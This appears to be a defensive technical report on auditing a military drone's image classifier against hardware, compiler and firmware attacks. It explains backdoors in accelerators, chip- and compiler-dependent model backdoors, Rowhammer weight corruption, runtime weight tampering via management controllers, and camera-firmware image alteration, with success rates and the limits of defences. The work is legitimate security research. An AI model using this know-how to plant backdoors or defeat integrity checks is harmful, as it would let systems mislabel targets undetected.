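A few triggered images would be enough for this comparison. If the attack succeeds 78% of the time, as in *Evil from Within*, and the results are independent, two images would produce at least one wrong label about 95% of the time. The team doesn't know the trigger pattern, so the images would have to come from recorded missions. The second computer can use the altered HAMLOCK weights without harm, since they give correct labels on hardware that hasn't been tampered with.

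The team should compare scores as well as labels. The circuit in *Evil from Within* replaces weights whenever the target model runs, whether or not the trigger is present, so the scores can change slightly on ordinary images even when the label stays the same. If the second computer reproduces the accelerator's rounding exactly, any difference in the scores is evidence of a fault, and the team might find this backdoor without seeing the trigger. HAMLOCK is harder to catch this way because its circuit doesn't change the scores until the trigger appears.

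If the accelerator returns exact results, Tramèr and Boneh's layer-by-layer check should detect both attacks during the flight. It would almost certainly detect replaced weights on the first frame where they changed a layer's result. It should also detect a circuit that changes the final scores after the multiplication. Nobody seems to have tested it against either attack.

Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers behind HAMLOCK, favours inspecting the finished silicon and monitoring the system while it runs. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, he said that tracking the model's internal behaviour "can be very effective" against backdoors and other attacks. Warnecke and colleagues accept that monitoring neurons may help, but warn that it takes significant extra computation and works against the purpose of having an accelerator. Monitoring can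 also fail if the readings come from the suspect chip, because the chip can report normal values.

Another option, suggested by Warnecke and colleagues, is to change the order in which the weights reach the accelerator. The contractor could, for example, reorder the neurons in one layer and make the matching change in the next. The model would give the same answers, but the circuit would put its replacement weights in the wrong places. This could disable the backdoor without revealing that it was there. The contractor would have to change the order regularly, because an attacker with access to the drone could copy the new arrangement.

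A more thorough version hides which memory addresses the accelerator uses. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes one such proposal for defending against circuits hidden in the memory controller, but calls it unrealistic for accelerators because it greatly increases the number of memory accesses.

An auditor with the chip's design files could search them for suspicious circuits. Thorat, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *TROJAN-GUARD*, trained a neural network to do this, and it found 92.3% of the trojans in their own dataset. But the drone's audit team doesn't have the design files, and the files wouldn't show a change made at the foundry. The circuits in HAMLOCK may also look harmless to a tool that examines only the hardware, because their purpose is hard to see without the altered model. Amgain and colleagues therefore want future design tools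 to check the compiled model and the chip layout together, which no existing tool does.

### What the evidence does to the four audit claims

A classifier's weights can remain the approved ones throughout the attack, as in *Evil from Within*, where the file never changes. With HAMLOCK, the weights are no longer the approved ones if the chip company altered the customer's model, and the team can discover this by repeating the conversion. If the attacker altered the model before the customer approved it, the weights are still the approved ones, but that is much less reassuring.

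The claim "This model behaves well on these tests" also remains true. The HAMLOCK model labels triggered images correctly on the auditor's machines, so even a test that included the trigger would give a result that is accurate for the model alone.

These attacks most weaken the claim "This device runs this model." Under the attack in *Evil from Within*, the claim is false, because the accelerator calculates with 30 of the model's weights changed while every hash still matches. With HAMLOCK, the device runs the approved model and then changes the answer. The team therefore needs evidence about the device's outputs, from recomputation or a check of its arithmetic, before it can sign a claim that the device's answers come from the approved model.

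If the team has tested the complete drone for long enough, it is still reasonable to expect the drone to behave well on ordinary images. That forecast is much weaker for images that an enemy has prepared. The experiments show that a chip can change a clean model's classifications, but they don't show how often anyone would attempt this, and Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that there have been no widespread reports of such attacks on AI accelerators. For trucks that an enemy may have painted, the forecast depends on who had the chance to alter the chip or reach the drone afterwards, and on whether an independent computer rechecks the labels before anyone acts on them.

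## Whether one model gives different answers on different honest chips

Two accelerators that nobody has tampered with can give the same image different labels, even with identical weights, because they round differently. These rounding differences seldom matter by accident, but a dishonest supplier can exploit them, and the audit team may miss the effect if it tests the model on a different chip from the one in the drone.

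### Why the order of addition matters

Neural networks often calculate in floating point, a number format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits (about seven in the common 32-bit version). The chip rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by rounding to whole numbers. Adding 100.4 and 0.4 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101, and adding 0.5 then gives 101.5, which rounds to 102. Adding 0.4 and 0.5 first gives 0.9, which rounds to 1, and adding 100.4 then gives 101.4, which rounds to 101.

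One layer of a classifier may add thousands of products for each output. A fast chip splits this sum into groups, adds up the groups in parallel and combines the results. Different chips group the products differently. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), Möller, Imgrund and colleagues added the squares of 10,000 copies of 0.01 on two Nvidia chips. The exact answer is 1, but an A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905. Neither chip is faulty, and their answers differ by less than one part in a million.

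The same model often gives different outputs on different honest chips. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, describe an earlier experiment in which one program ran the same classifier on 75 computers and produced as many as 26 distinct sets of outputs. In their own test of a small 32-bit classifier, changing only the software library on one processor altered the scores for all 1,000 images but none of the labels.

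### When a rounding difference changes a label

The drone's software reports a military vehicle when that label's score exceeds 0.30, and otherwise a civilian one. Suppose an image scores 0.3000005 on one chip and 0.2999996 on another. This gap, about the same as the one between the A100 and the H100, changes the label from "military" to "civilian". If the image had scored 0.31 on the first chip, the gap would have had to be about 11,000 times as large to change the label.

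If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shift of that size would change roughly one label in 1.1 million. A fleet of 500 drones produces 54 million frames in an hour, so about 50 labels would change. The true number is probably lower because most real scores lie well away from the threshold, and the labels that did change would be on frames where the classifier was already almost undecided.

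Calculating with more digits makes accidental changes rarer but doesn't rule them out. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between a language model's top two choices at 2.6 million points. For small gaps, the share of choices at risk of changing was proportional to the rounding difference, so ten times the precision gave a tenth of the changes.

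Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, asked the same language model on two different chips whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The model favoured "no" by 62% to 38% on an A100 and "yes" by 56% to 44% on an H100. The two systems also ran different software, so the chips may not account for the whole difference.

### Why 8-bit models disagree more often

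The drone's classifier uses 8-bit integers, which a chip can multiply and add exactly. But after each layer the chip must round when it scales the large sums back down to 8 bits. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so a tiny difference before rounding can move the result to the next value.

In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran the same 8-bit image classifier on several processors with the quantization scales held fixed. Two processors that used the same integer routine gave the same label for all 1,000 images. Pairs that used different routines matched on only 958 to 965 images. One of these pairs was the graphics processor and the general-purpose processor of an Nvidia Jetson Orin, which belongs to the same family as the V2U's module. The 32-bit version of the model gave identical labels on both processors in every pair tested.

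The error rates were nearly the same even though d was about 4%, so overall accuracy did not reveal the disagreements. The same was true of the phones that Cidon and colleagues tested.

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found much better agreement between two Raspberry Pi processors, which produced identical 8-bit outputs for 500 images on each of two models despite using different instructions to multiply and add. The results are compatible if the software rescaled the sums in the same way on both processors. An auditor therefore can't tell whether two chips will agree just from knowing that a model is 8-bit, and has to compare their outputs.

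Some chips also replace a model's quantization. Shin gave a Qualcomm accelerator a model that was already quantized, but the chip ignored the model's scales without reporting an error, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. A basic test would catch a failure that large, but a smaller one might be mistaken for ordinary quantization loss.

### Backdoors that depend on the chip

Möller and colleagues showed that a supplier could prepare a model that mislabels a chosen image on one chip and labels it correctly on another. The chip triggers the error, so the image needs no special pattern. The error is hard to investigate because the model may give the right answer when an analyst reruns the image on a workstation with a different chip.

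They tested three vision models on five Nvidia configurations: an H100, an A100, an A100 in a mode that divides it between users, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. For each pair of configurations, they made 100 attempts with randomly chosen images. The success rate was above 94% for every combination of model and pair except ResNet-18 on the two A100 configurations, which computed identically and so left no difference to exploit. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not expose them.

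Making just one configuration give the wrong label while all the others gave the right one was harder, but it still worked in 64% to 99% of attempts. The success rate stayed above 50% for up to four chosen images in one model, but larger sets made the attack ineffective.

This attack would be difficult to carry out through the drone's camera, which never produces exactly the same pixel values twice. The backdoors kept working under random changes of up to about 1,000 times the smallest step in a 32-bit number, but quickly failed beyond that limit. A change of one brightness level in an 8-bit image is at least 60 times larger than the limit. The attack is better suited to images that arrive as unaltered files, such as satellite photographs from an archive. The experiments also used 16-bit and 32-bit floating point on large graphics chips, so they don't show how well the attack would work on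 a drone's 8-bit accelerator.

Recomputing on a second computer could expose the wrong label if that computer's chip rounds differently, but the mismatch wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the first chip. The team would also have to consider whether the supplier had tampered with the model.

### What the defences cost

Möller and colleagues tried four defences on the backdoors they had created.

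| Defence | Backdoors that still worked |
|---|---|
| Adding noise to the input | Most at low noise, with a rapid fall above the level described earlier |
| Processing images in batches | About 100%, 50%, 20% or 0%, depending on the model and chips |
| Switching a 32-bit model to mixed precision | About 25% for the vision transformer ViT, 10% for ResNet-18 and 20% for EfficientNetV2-S |
| One step of fine-tuning | 5.98% for ViT, 0.34% for ResNet-18 and 0.00% for EfficientNetV2-S |

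Mixed precision does part of the calculation with 16-bit numbers. Fine-tuning trains the finished model a little more, here on 256 clean images per step. Möller and colleagues recommend fine-tuning because it removed far more backdoors than the passive changes did. After three steps, 0.62%, 0.22% and 0.00% of the backdoors remained.

A fine-tuned model is no longer the model the team audited, though. Its hash is different, and some of its labels may have changed. The ministry would have to fine-tune the model first, then compile it, record the new hash and repeat the tests on the drone. It would also need trainable weights and suitable labelled images, which a supplier that delivers only compiled code may refuse to provide.

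Fine-tuning isn't a guarantee either. The backdoors in these tests were not built to resist it, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how to construct a network that standard training doesn't change. The ministry should choose the fine-tuning images itself and keep them secret, so a supplier can't prepare for them.

### Compilers as a second dependency

A compiler can change a model's rounding even when the chip stays the same. To save time, it might replace (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but a computer rounds them differently.

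Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, using official, unmodified compilers. They prepared six image classifiers in which a small pattern in the corner of a picture had no effect before compilation. After compilation, the pattern produced the attacker's label at least 96.6% of the time, across three compilers and two types of processor. On ordinary images, the compiled and uncompiled models gave the same label at least 99.9% of the time. Four backdoor detectors, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP, gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean ones.

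This attack is more worrying for the drone than the one by Möller and colleagues, because the pattern works on many images, not just a chosen one. But the researchers added it digitally, so a painted version would still have to work when captured by the camera.

The backdoor can also be specific to one setup. In one test, it worked on 99.79% of triggered images with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics chip, but only at chance level with five other combinations of compiler and processor. An audit that used any of those five would have missed it. Switching compilers isn't a dependable defence, though, because some other backdoors also worked with compilers the attacker had not targeted.

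Chen and colleagues then looked for accidental cases in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. In 31 of them, they found a set of pixel values that made the compiled model's label differ from the original's at least 80% of the time when the other pixels were randomised. The sets were large, and the researchers found them by searching for images on which the top two scores were almost tied, so this is weak evidence that an ordinary scene would cause the same error. Compilation changed none of the labels on 100 randomly selected test images.

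Fine-tuning helped less here than against the chip-dependent backdoors. It reduced the attack's success from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5% on three models. Clean models gave the attacker's label to 10%, 10% and 1% of the same images by chance. The team should test the compiled model directly on images with patterns added by a red team. It can also run query-only detectors such as STRIP, but methods that need the weights may not work on compiled code.

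### Identifying the hardware from its answers

Rounding differences can also help an auditor by giving clues about the machine that produced them. Zhang and colleagues trained software to recognise a chip from the low-order digits of a model's scores. With access to the model, the software distinguished real hardware setups with 83.9% to 100% accuracy. The lowest figure came from a language-model test with 18 combinations of chip, number format and software, where guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. Without access to the model, accuracy was at most about three times that of guessing.

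They suggest using the method to check a hardware bill of materials. The audit team could record a trusted drone's scores on a fixed set of images, then run the same images on the other 499 drones. If a distributor had substituted a different type of accelerator, the low-order digits of the scores would probably differ. This is a useful addition to the identity check because it doesn't rely on a secret key that someone could copy.

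The method couldn't distinguish between two similar Nvidia chips, the Quadro RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti, because they computed identically. It also needs the same batch size in both runs. A supplier can disguise a chip by adding noise to the scores, and a genuine chip with a dormant malicious circuit would look normal.

An enemy could use the same technique. Wimbauer and colleagues identified the graphics chip and two layers of software behind a language model from its written answers alone. They needed as few as 113 questions and made no mistakes when the model's random sampling was turned off. They first had to build reference copies of all 30 candidate systems, which an outsider couldn't do for secret military hardware. But someone who could obtain the parts and query the system might learn which chip to target.

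### What the audit should record

An auditor should report the exact chip, compiler, precision and batch size with each result, because changing any of them can change the classifier's labels. For a quantized model, the auditor should also identify the calibration images, which the compiler uses to choose the quantization scales. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, measured several of these effects on 7,854 images.

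| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Chip and operating mode | Dividing an A100 between users changed its results enough to support a backdoor in two of the three models that Möller and colleagues tested |
| Compiler and version | The 8-bit versions of one EfficientNet model changed 17% of labels with ExecuTorch and 98% with TensorRT, according to Rane |
| Precision | TensorRT's default setting reduced the precision of a nominally 32-bit model and changed nine labels, according to Rane |
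| Calibration images | Two 8-bit versions of ResNet-50 from different calibration samples disagreed on 3.44% of labels, according to Rane |
| Batch size | A chip may group its additions differently when it processes several images together |

The team should record what the device ran, not what the contractor requested. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra configured one program to use a fast software library. The program accepted the setting but used a different library without any error message, and they found this out only from the log of each run.

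Naming the configuration would be impractical if every small update required a full audit. Rane offers a first check that takes little compute. The team runs the original model on a pool of training images and keeps the 200 on which its two highest scores are closest. After each change, the team compares the new labels on those 200 images with the original ones. This check caught all 40 image-model conversions that changed at least 0.5% of labels and raised no false alarms on 27 conversions that changed none. With 200 random images, it caught 95%.

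Accuracy would have been a poor substitute for comparing labels. One 8-bit version of ResNet-50 changed 4.07% of labels, but its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points because it corrected 102 errors and introduced 114. Rane's check is for accidental changes and would probably miss a backdoor that affects only a chosen image or pattern.

### Whether deterministic arithmetic would remove the problem

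If every chip performed the same operations in the same order with the same rounding, a given model would produce identical results on all of them. A backdoor that depends on differences between honest chips would then have no differences to exploit, as with the two A100 configurations on ResNet-18.

Cooper and colleagues have shown that different chip architectures can give identical results for most of a language model's calculation. Their software fixes the order of additions in the model's matrix multiplications and avoids the specialised circuits whose rounding Nvidia doesn't document. The multiplications matched to the last bit on an A100, an L40S and an H100 in all seven test cases. *EigenAI* (2026) had stated that deterministic inference requires everyone to use a single chip architecture, which is too strict for this part of the calculation.

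With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, 31% to 100% of the test problems produced different text on at least two of these chips. The new software reduced this share to zero in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, one problem still produced different text because the software did not control part of the calculation. A complete solution would therefore have to control every operation. Cooper and colleagues describe agreement between different manufacturers' chips as an open problem.

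Determinism can also slow computation. Cooper and colleagues cite an earlier method that made results independent of batch size but slowed matrix multiplication by about 20%. Their own method is faster than the previous best way of getting nearly consistent results across chips, but it does not use the chip's fastest circuits.

An 8-bit classifier may be easier to fix, since only the rescaling step has to be corrected. Shin cites work on language models in which restricting the scales to powers of two made different integer routines produce identical results. That restriction might reduce accuracy, and a buyer can't impose it on an accelerator whose rescaling is built into its circuits. The ministry could instead require the chip company to document its rounding rules, so that the team can reproduce them on its own computer.

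Identical arithmetic would make a malicious circuit easier to detect, because the team could no longer attribute a small mismatch to normal rounding. It wouldn't stop the circuit from changing an answer or remove a backdoor from the weights.

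## Whether firmware, memory and sensors can mislead an audited classifier

An attacker can make the drone miss a truck by tampering with the firmware, memory or camera, without altering the accelerator. The accelerator uses whatever weights it fetches from memory, the firmware controls what goes into that memory, and the camera supplies the image. All of these parts can change after the team has signed its audit, and most are easier to reach than the inside of a chip.

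| Part | What the auditor can read | What can change after the audit | What can detect the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board firmware | The stored file, if the team can copy it off the device | The code and its security settings | A hash taken with separate equipment; attestation |
| Working memory | Almost nothing during a calculation | Single bits or whole weights, until the next restart | Error counters, reference images, recomputation |
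| Camera firmware and image processor | Finished pictures, but seldom the code or raw data | The colour, sharpness or content of every image | A test scene, a second camera, signed raw images |
| Lens and sensor | A datasheet and sample pictures | Wear, dirt, replacement, interference from outside | A test scene, a second camera |

### What a management controller can reach

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to manage the server remotely. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains that the controller can change start-up settings, install firmware and control how the server boots. It works independently of the server's operating system, so security software on that system may never detect an intruder in the controller.

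A small drone probably has no such controller, but the ministry's servers almost certainly do. An attacker who took over the server that rechecks the drone's labels could make it report that everything matched. The contractor's servers, which train and compile the model, are exposed in the same way.

Nvidia's security researchers examined a widely used version of this firmware, made by American Megatrends (AMI). They had no source code and worked from a copy of the firmware taken from a device. They found 18 vulnerabilities and developed working attacks for nine of them. One weakness in the login process had been public since 2013. The researchers got into the server's operating system from the controller without a user's password. They also confirmed that they could switch off Secure Boot, which stops unsigned software from loading at start-up. They reported the flaws to AMI.

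The review shows that firmware can be examined even when its source code is secret, which is encouraging for auditors. But the work took specialists, and the team would need similar skills for each new version. Finding 18 flaws also doesn't show how many remain, and a deliberate backdoor may look like an ordinary programming mistake.

Attackers already use flaws of this kind. In March 2025 Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, disclosed one that let a remote attacker bypass the login on AMI's controllers. According to Eclypsium's *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI*, it became the first management-controller flaw on the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited.

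Signed firmware reduces the risk, but the signature check can have flaws. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes how the security company Binarly found ways to get malicious controller firmware past that check, although an attacker would first need control of the controller. The team should use separate equipment to read the firmware and compute its hash, because a compromised controller can report any version number. Nvidia advises keeping controllers on an isolated network and watching for changes to their firmware, settings and logins. The team should store logs of this activity on another machine, where an intruder in the controller can't edit them.

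### Changing the weights of a running model

In October 2026, Eclypsium showed that someone with enough control over a server can change a language model's weights while the model is running. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the work, which used Nvidia hardware, as a collaboration with Nvidia. Lyngaas (2026) was the first to report the finding, in CNN's *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

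*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes an attack that made a model give a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another example, the model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care. The attack took less than a minute, and users would have noticed nothing.

An audit that checks the model's file would not catch a difference between the model that the server loaded and the one producing answers, because a hash taken at start-up covers only the loaded model. *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's term for this problem, an "integrity gap".

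The attack's requirements are hard to meet. Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, reports that certain security settings must be off and that the attacker needs access to the management controller or to a data processing unit, a separate processor that handles a server's network and storage traffic. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route.

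Eclypsium's result is compatible with Nvidia's reply, because the demonstration shows what can happen without the protections. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the protections are on and whether anyone could turn them off later. In Nvidia's own review, a compromised controller was able to disable Secure Boot, so a record that a protection was on during the audit is weak evidence that it is still on months later.

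Eclypsium has a commercial interest in alarming people about firmware, but Nvidia took part in the work. Kalaycı adds that two independent hardware-security experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. The target was a language model, not a classifier, which is a more important limitation here. But a classifier also keeps its weights in memory, so an attacker with the same access could overwrite them. *Evil from Within* showed that changing a few weights can be enough.

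An attacker may not need to compromise the firmware. In *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Geller (2026) describes the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. On the drone, the host machine would be the general-purpose processor that loads the model and reports the labels.

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* says the company's protections for sensitive workloads stop administrators and other privileged insiders from seeing a model's weights through normal controls, but it excludes physical attacks. That exclusion matters more for a drone than for a guarded server, because an enemy who captures the drone can attempt physical attacks without time pressure.

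Recomputing a classifier's outputs with the approved weights can expose a change, whether it came through firmware, the operating system or the memory chips. Osborne (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing, in *AI's hidden attack surface*, that nobody can vouch for a model's integrity without vouching for the silicon it runs on.

### How reading one row of memory can change another

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge and arranges the bits in rows. The charges leak, so the chip has to restore them many times a second. Repeatedly accessing one row makes neighbouring rows leak faster, so their bits can flip before the chip restores them. Engineers call this effect Rowhammer. As the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* explains, the errors appear in memory that an attacker hasn't directly accessed, so ordinary access permissions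 don't prevent them.

Researchers had known for over a decade that Rowhammer could flip bits in ordinary computer memory when Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced it on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. They found eight bits they could flip in the parts of memory they tested. By flipping one of them, they cut the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among its 1,000 labels.

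One bit can do so much damage because of how a computer stores the weights. These models used 16-bit floating point, in which some bits hold a number's significant digits and others hold an exponent that sets its size. Flipping the top bit of the exponent changes a weight of 0.25 to 16,384, while flipping the last bit of the significant digits changes it to about 0.2502. In the experiments, flips among the significant digits reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

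The 0.08% was the worst result from 50 attempts, each of which placed a different weight over the vulnerable bit. But on average, an attacker needed only eight attempts to cut the accuracy of the five classifiers tested by more than 99%.

The drone's 8-bit model should be harder to ruin with one bit flip. At worst, one flip changes the weight stored as 49, which means 0.49, to −79, or −0.79. That is a large error for one weight, but not large enough to swamp the rest of the calculation. However, the scales that convert between integers and real values may still be in floating point, and a flip in one of those could affect a whole layer. Lin and colleagues did not test 8-bit models.

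### Wrecking accuracy and steering a label

A classifier that is wrong almost every time is easy to notice. The drone could run ten reference images with known labels every minute, which would use about 0.6% of its capacity at 30 frames a second. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.08% would have less than a 1% chance of getting any of them right.

An enemy hiding a convoy would rather change only certain labels and leave the classifier otherwise accurate. This is much harder to do with Rowhammer. The attacker has to find weights whose alteration has the desired effect and flip exactly the right bits in them, but can't choose where the memory chip's weak spots are, because they depend on how it was manufactured. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that planted backdoors by flipping bits in ordinary computer memory, but their own experiment on the graphics card only reduced accuracy.

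Later attacks make steering more plausible by using Rowhammer to take over the whole computer. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) summarises three that researchers revealed in April 2026. In two, GDDRHammer and GeForge, flipping bits on a graphics card gave the attacker full control of the host machine's memory. Both work only when the IOMMU, a unit that limits which memory each device can use, is off. The third works even with the IOMMU on. An attacker with this much control can change any weight with ordinary write commands, and so does not need to find weak bits in the right places.

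None of the three teams demonstrated this last step on a classifier. If it worked, all ten reference images would pass and the classifier would mislabel only the enemy's trucks. Recomputing a sample of recorded frames could catch this, but inspecting the drone later might not, because working memory loses its contents when the power goes off and the next start-up loads the correct weights from storage.

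### When error correction isn't enough

Nvidia's main recommended defence against Rowhammer on graphics cards is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits alongside the data. On the A6000, one extra byte appears to protect each 16 bytes. The card can repair one flipped bit in such a group, and can detect two but not repair them. Three flips can look like a single one, in which case the card "repairs" the wrong bit and continues running.

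Error correction was enough to stop the earlier attacks because they flipped so few bits. With error correction off, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) flipped up to 23,500 times as many bits as *GPUHammer* had, and between about 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte on four types of Nvidia card. With error correction on, attacks on four sections of the A6000's memory caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it didn't detect.

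The detected errors occurred about once an hour. Each one stopped every program on the card and required a reset, so an attacker could use them to make a classifier unavailable. The undetected error was more dangerous because, after about four days of preparation, it let the researchers take complete control of the host machine, even with error correction and the IOMMU on.

Rowhammer attempts leave traces. The card counts the errors it corrects, and a sudden rise suggests an attack or a failing chip. But Lin and colleagues found that this counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Nvidia's cards also retire damaged rows of memory. A burst of retirements is another warning, though an undetected error doesn't trigger a retirement. The team should record both counts after every mission and investigate any rise well before the error counter becomes unreliable.

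These results don't apply to every memory chip. The researchers also tried the 2026 attack on newer cards with the same type of memory and on cards with two other types, and it flipped no bits. The drone probably uses low-power memory like that in a phone. Researchers have flipped bits in some phones too, but that doesn't show whether the drone's chip is vulnerable. The hardware bill of materials should therefore list the exact memory part.

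The attacker also has to run a program on the same machine. That is easy on a rented graphics card that several customers share. It is much harder on a drone that runs only approved software, and an attacker who could do so might find simpler ways to cause harm. Rowhammer is probably a greater threat to the servers that prepare the model and check its results than to the drone. The ministry shouldn't recheck labels on shared, rented hardware.

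### How a camera can mislead both computers

A camera's image processor alters every picture even when it works as intended, and Cidon and colleagues found that these alterations can change a label. New camera firmware that sharpens edges or changes the colours could therefore change the drone's labels even if the model stays the same.

An enemy who knows which camera the drone uses can exploit how that camera processes images. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) describes image changes that fooled a classifier after one image processor had handled them, but not after others had. On processors made for cars, attacks on a chosen processor succeeded 92% of the time. An audit that tested the same classifier with a different camera could miss this weakness.

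Light from an outside source can also interfere with a classifier's camera. Most digital cameras read an image line by line, so a rapidly flickering light can brighten some lines and not others. In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) used a laser this way to hide up to 75% of the objects that detection software would otherwise have found. The attacker must aim the laser at the lens, which is difficult with a moving drone, and an operator might notice the stripes in the picture.

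The cameras in these two studies worked as intended. A dishonest supplier could do more, because a camera's firmware can change any pixel before the image leaves the camera. Suppose the firmware recognises a pattern on a truck's roof and replaces the truck with empty road. Recomputing the result from the altered image would also find no vehicle, a proof of inference would be valid, and attestation would confirm that the accelerator had loaded the right model.

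Even rechecking every frame wouldn't help. If s(x) is the picture that an accurate camera would take of a scene x, and s′(x) is the altered picture, the drone computes F(s′(x); h) and the checker computes F(s′(x)). These results agree because neither computer ever receives s(x).

To detect the alteration, the team needs another view of the road, which a second camera from an unrelated supplier could provide, ideally with its own connection to the checker. Two cameras sometimes lead to different labels even when neither one's images have been altered, so a single disagreement is weak evidence. The team has a much better reason to investigate if a truck is in view for ten seconds and one camera shows it in most of the 300 frames while the other never does.

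As an inexpensive check, the crew could point the camera at a chart and a few model vehicles before each flight and compare the picture with an earlier one. This would reveal a dirty lens, a replaced sensor or firmware that changes the colours, but not firmware that interferes only when it detects a pattern the crew has never seen.

### What a signature on an image proves

Some cameras can sign each picture when they take it, much as a vendor signs firmware, so a later change to any pixel is detectable. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for such signatures, and Leica released the first camera with built-in support for it in 2023.

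For the drone, this would protect the image on its way from the camera to the accelerator and the storage drive. Each signature should also cover the time and a frame number, or an attacker could replace the current image of the road with a correctly signed one from the day before.

However, the signature can reveal only changes made after signing. Cameras usually sign the finished picture, so if the image processor has already erased the truck, the camera signs the empty road. If the sensor itself signed the raw data, the checker could repeat the image processing with its own software and compare the result with what the accelerator received. This would expose tampering by the image processor, but not by the sensor.

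Raw data takes up much more space. A 12-megapixel sensor that records 12 bits per pixel produces 18 megabytes per frame, so at 30 frames per second, keeping a random 5% of an hour's frames would take about 97 gigabytes. A good solid-state drive can handle that. Finding a supplier that will sell a sensor with a signing key and document its image processing well enough for the team to repeat it is likely to be harder.

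Signing systems can fail for ordinary reasons as well. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a user found that the multiple-exposure mode could produce a signed picture containing an image the camera hadn't taken. Even a signing system that works perfectly doesn't establish what was in front of the lens. If an enemy covers a truck with a sheet painted to look like a road, the camera will sign the picture of the sheet as authentic.

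### Which changes should require a new audit

The parts of the drone most likely to change in service are its firmware, settings, memory contents and any component a mechanic can replace. The accelerator's circuits stay the same, but a depot can swap the whole board. A full audit after every change would ground much of the fleet, so the ministry should decide in advance how much of the audit to repeat.

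| Event | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| New model, compiler, quantization settings or type of accelerator | Carry out a new audit, including system-level tests |
| New type of camera, lens or image processor | Repeat all tests that start with a real scene |
| Firmware update for the board, accelerator or camera | Check the hash, compare labels on stored images, and photograph the test scene; start a new audit if labels change more than an agreed limit |
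| Replacement with the same part | Check its identity, then run the stored images and test scene |
| Supplier changes a factory or component but keeps the part number | Test samples from the new batch as if the part were new |
| Repair outside the ministry's control | Read the firmware with separate equipment, inspect the boards, and recheck a larger share of frames on the next missions |
| Loss and recovery in enemy territory | Revoke the drone's keys and don't return it to service without a new audit of that unit |
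| Unexplained memory errors or labels that don't match on recomputation | Ground the drone, preserve its data before switching it off, and check others with the same parts |
| Newly disclosed flaw or stolen signing key | Find the affected drones from the bill of materials, fix them and repeat the relevant checks |

Some changes go unrecorded, such as a lens gradually losing its coating or an intruder altering a drone. The automatic checks should therefore run on every drone before each mission, and a few drones chosen at random should also get a deeper inspection. If someone has tampered with five of the 500 drones, inspecting ten at random has only about a 10% chance of including one of them. Drawing a fresh random sample of ten every month raises that chance to about 70% over a year, but the inspection must also be able to recognise the tampering.

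## Whether a finished chip can be inspected for hidden circuits

The drone's audit so far has not involved looking inside the accelerator. An inspector can search the chip for hidden circuits by running it and checking its outputs, measuring its power use or timing, or photographing the silicon.

| Inspection | What the inspector compares | Golden reference needed | Effect on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
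| Electrical tests | The chip's outputs with those the design should produce | A correct specification, but no golden chip | None |
| Power, electromagnetic or timing measurements | The chip's physical behaviour with an expected profile | Usually a golden chip | None |
| Electron-microscope imaging | The shapes in the silicon with a layout file or another chip | A trusted layout or a golden chip | Destroys it |
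| X-ray imaging | The same shapes, in three dimensions | A trusted layout or a golden chip | None in principle, though the sharpest image so far required cutting out a sample |

### Tests that leave the chip intact

Chip factories already test their products electrically by feeding in patterns of ones and zeros and comparing the outputs with the expected results. A broken wire spoils the output for many patterns, so the test finds it quickly. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, point out that tests designed to find defects do little to detect an extra function that rarely activates. Nobody can try every input to find such a function, as with the 64-bit trigger discussed earlier.

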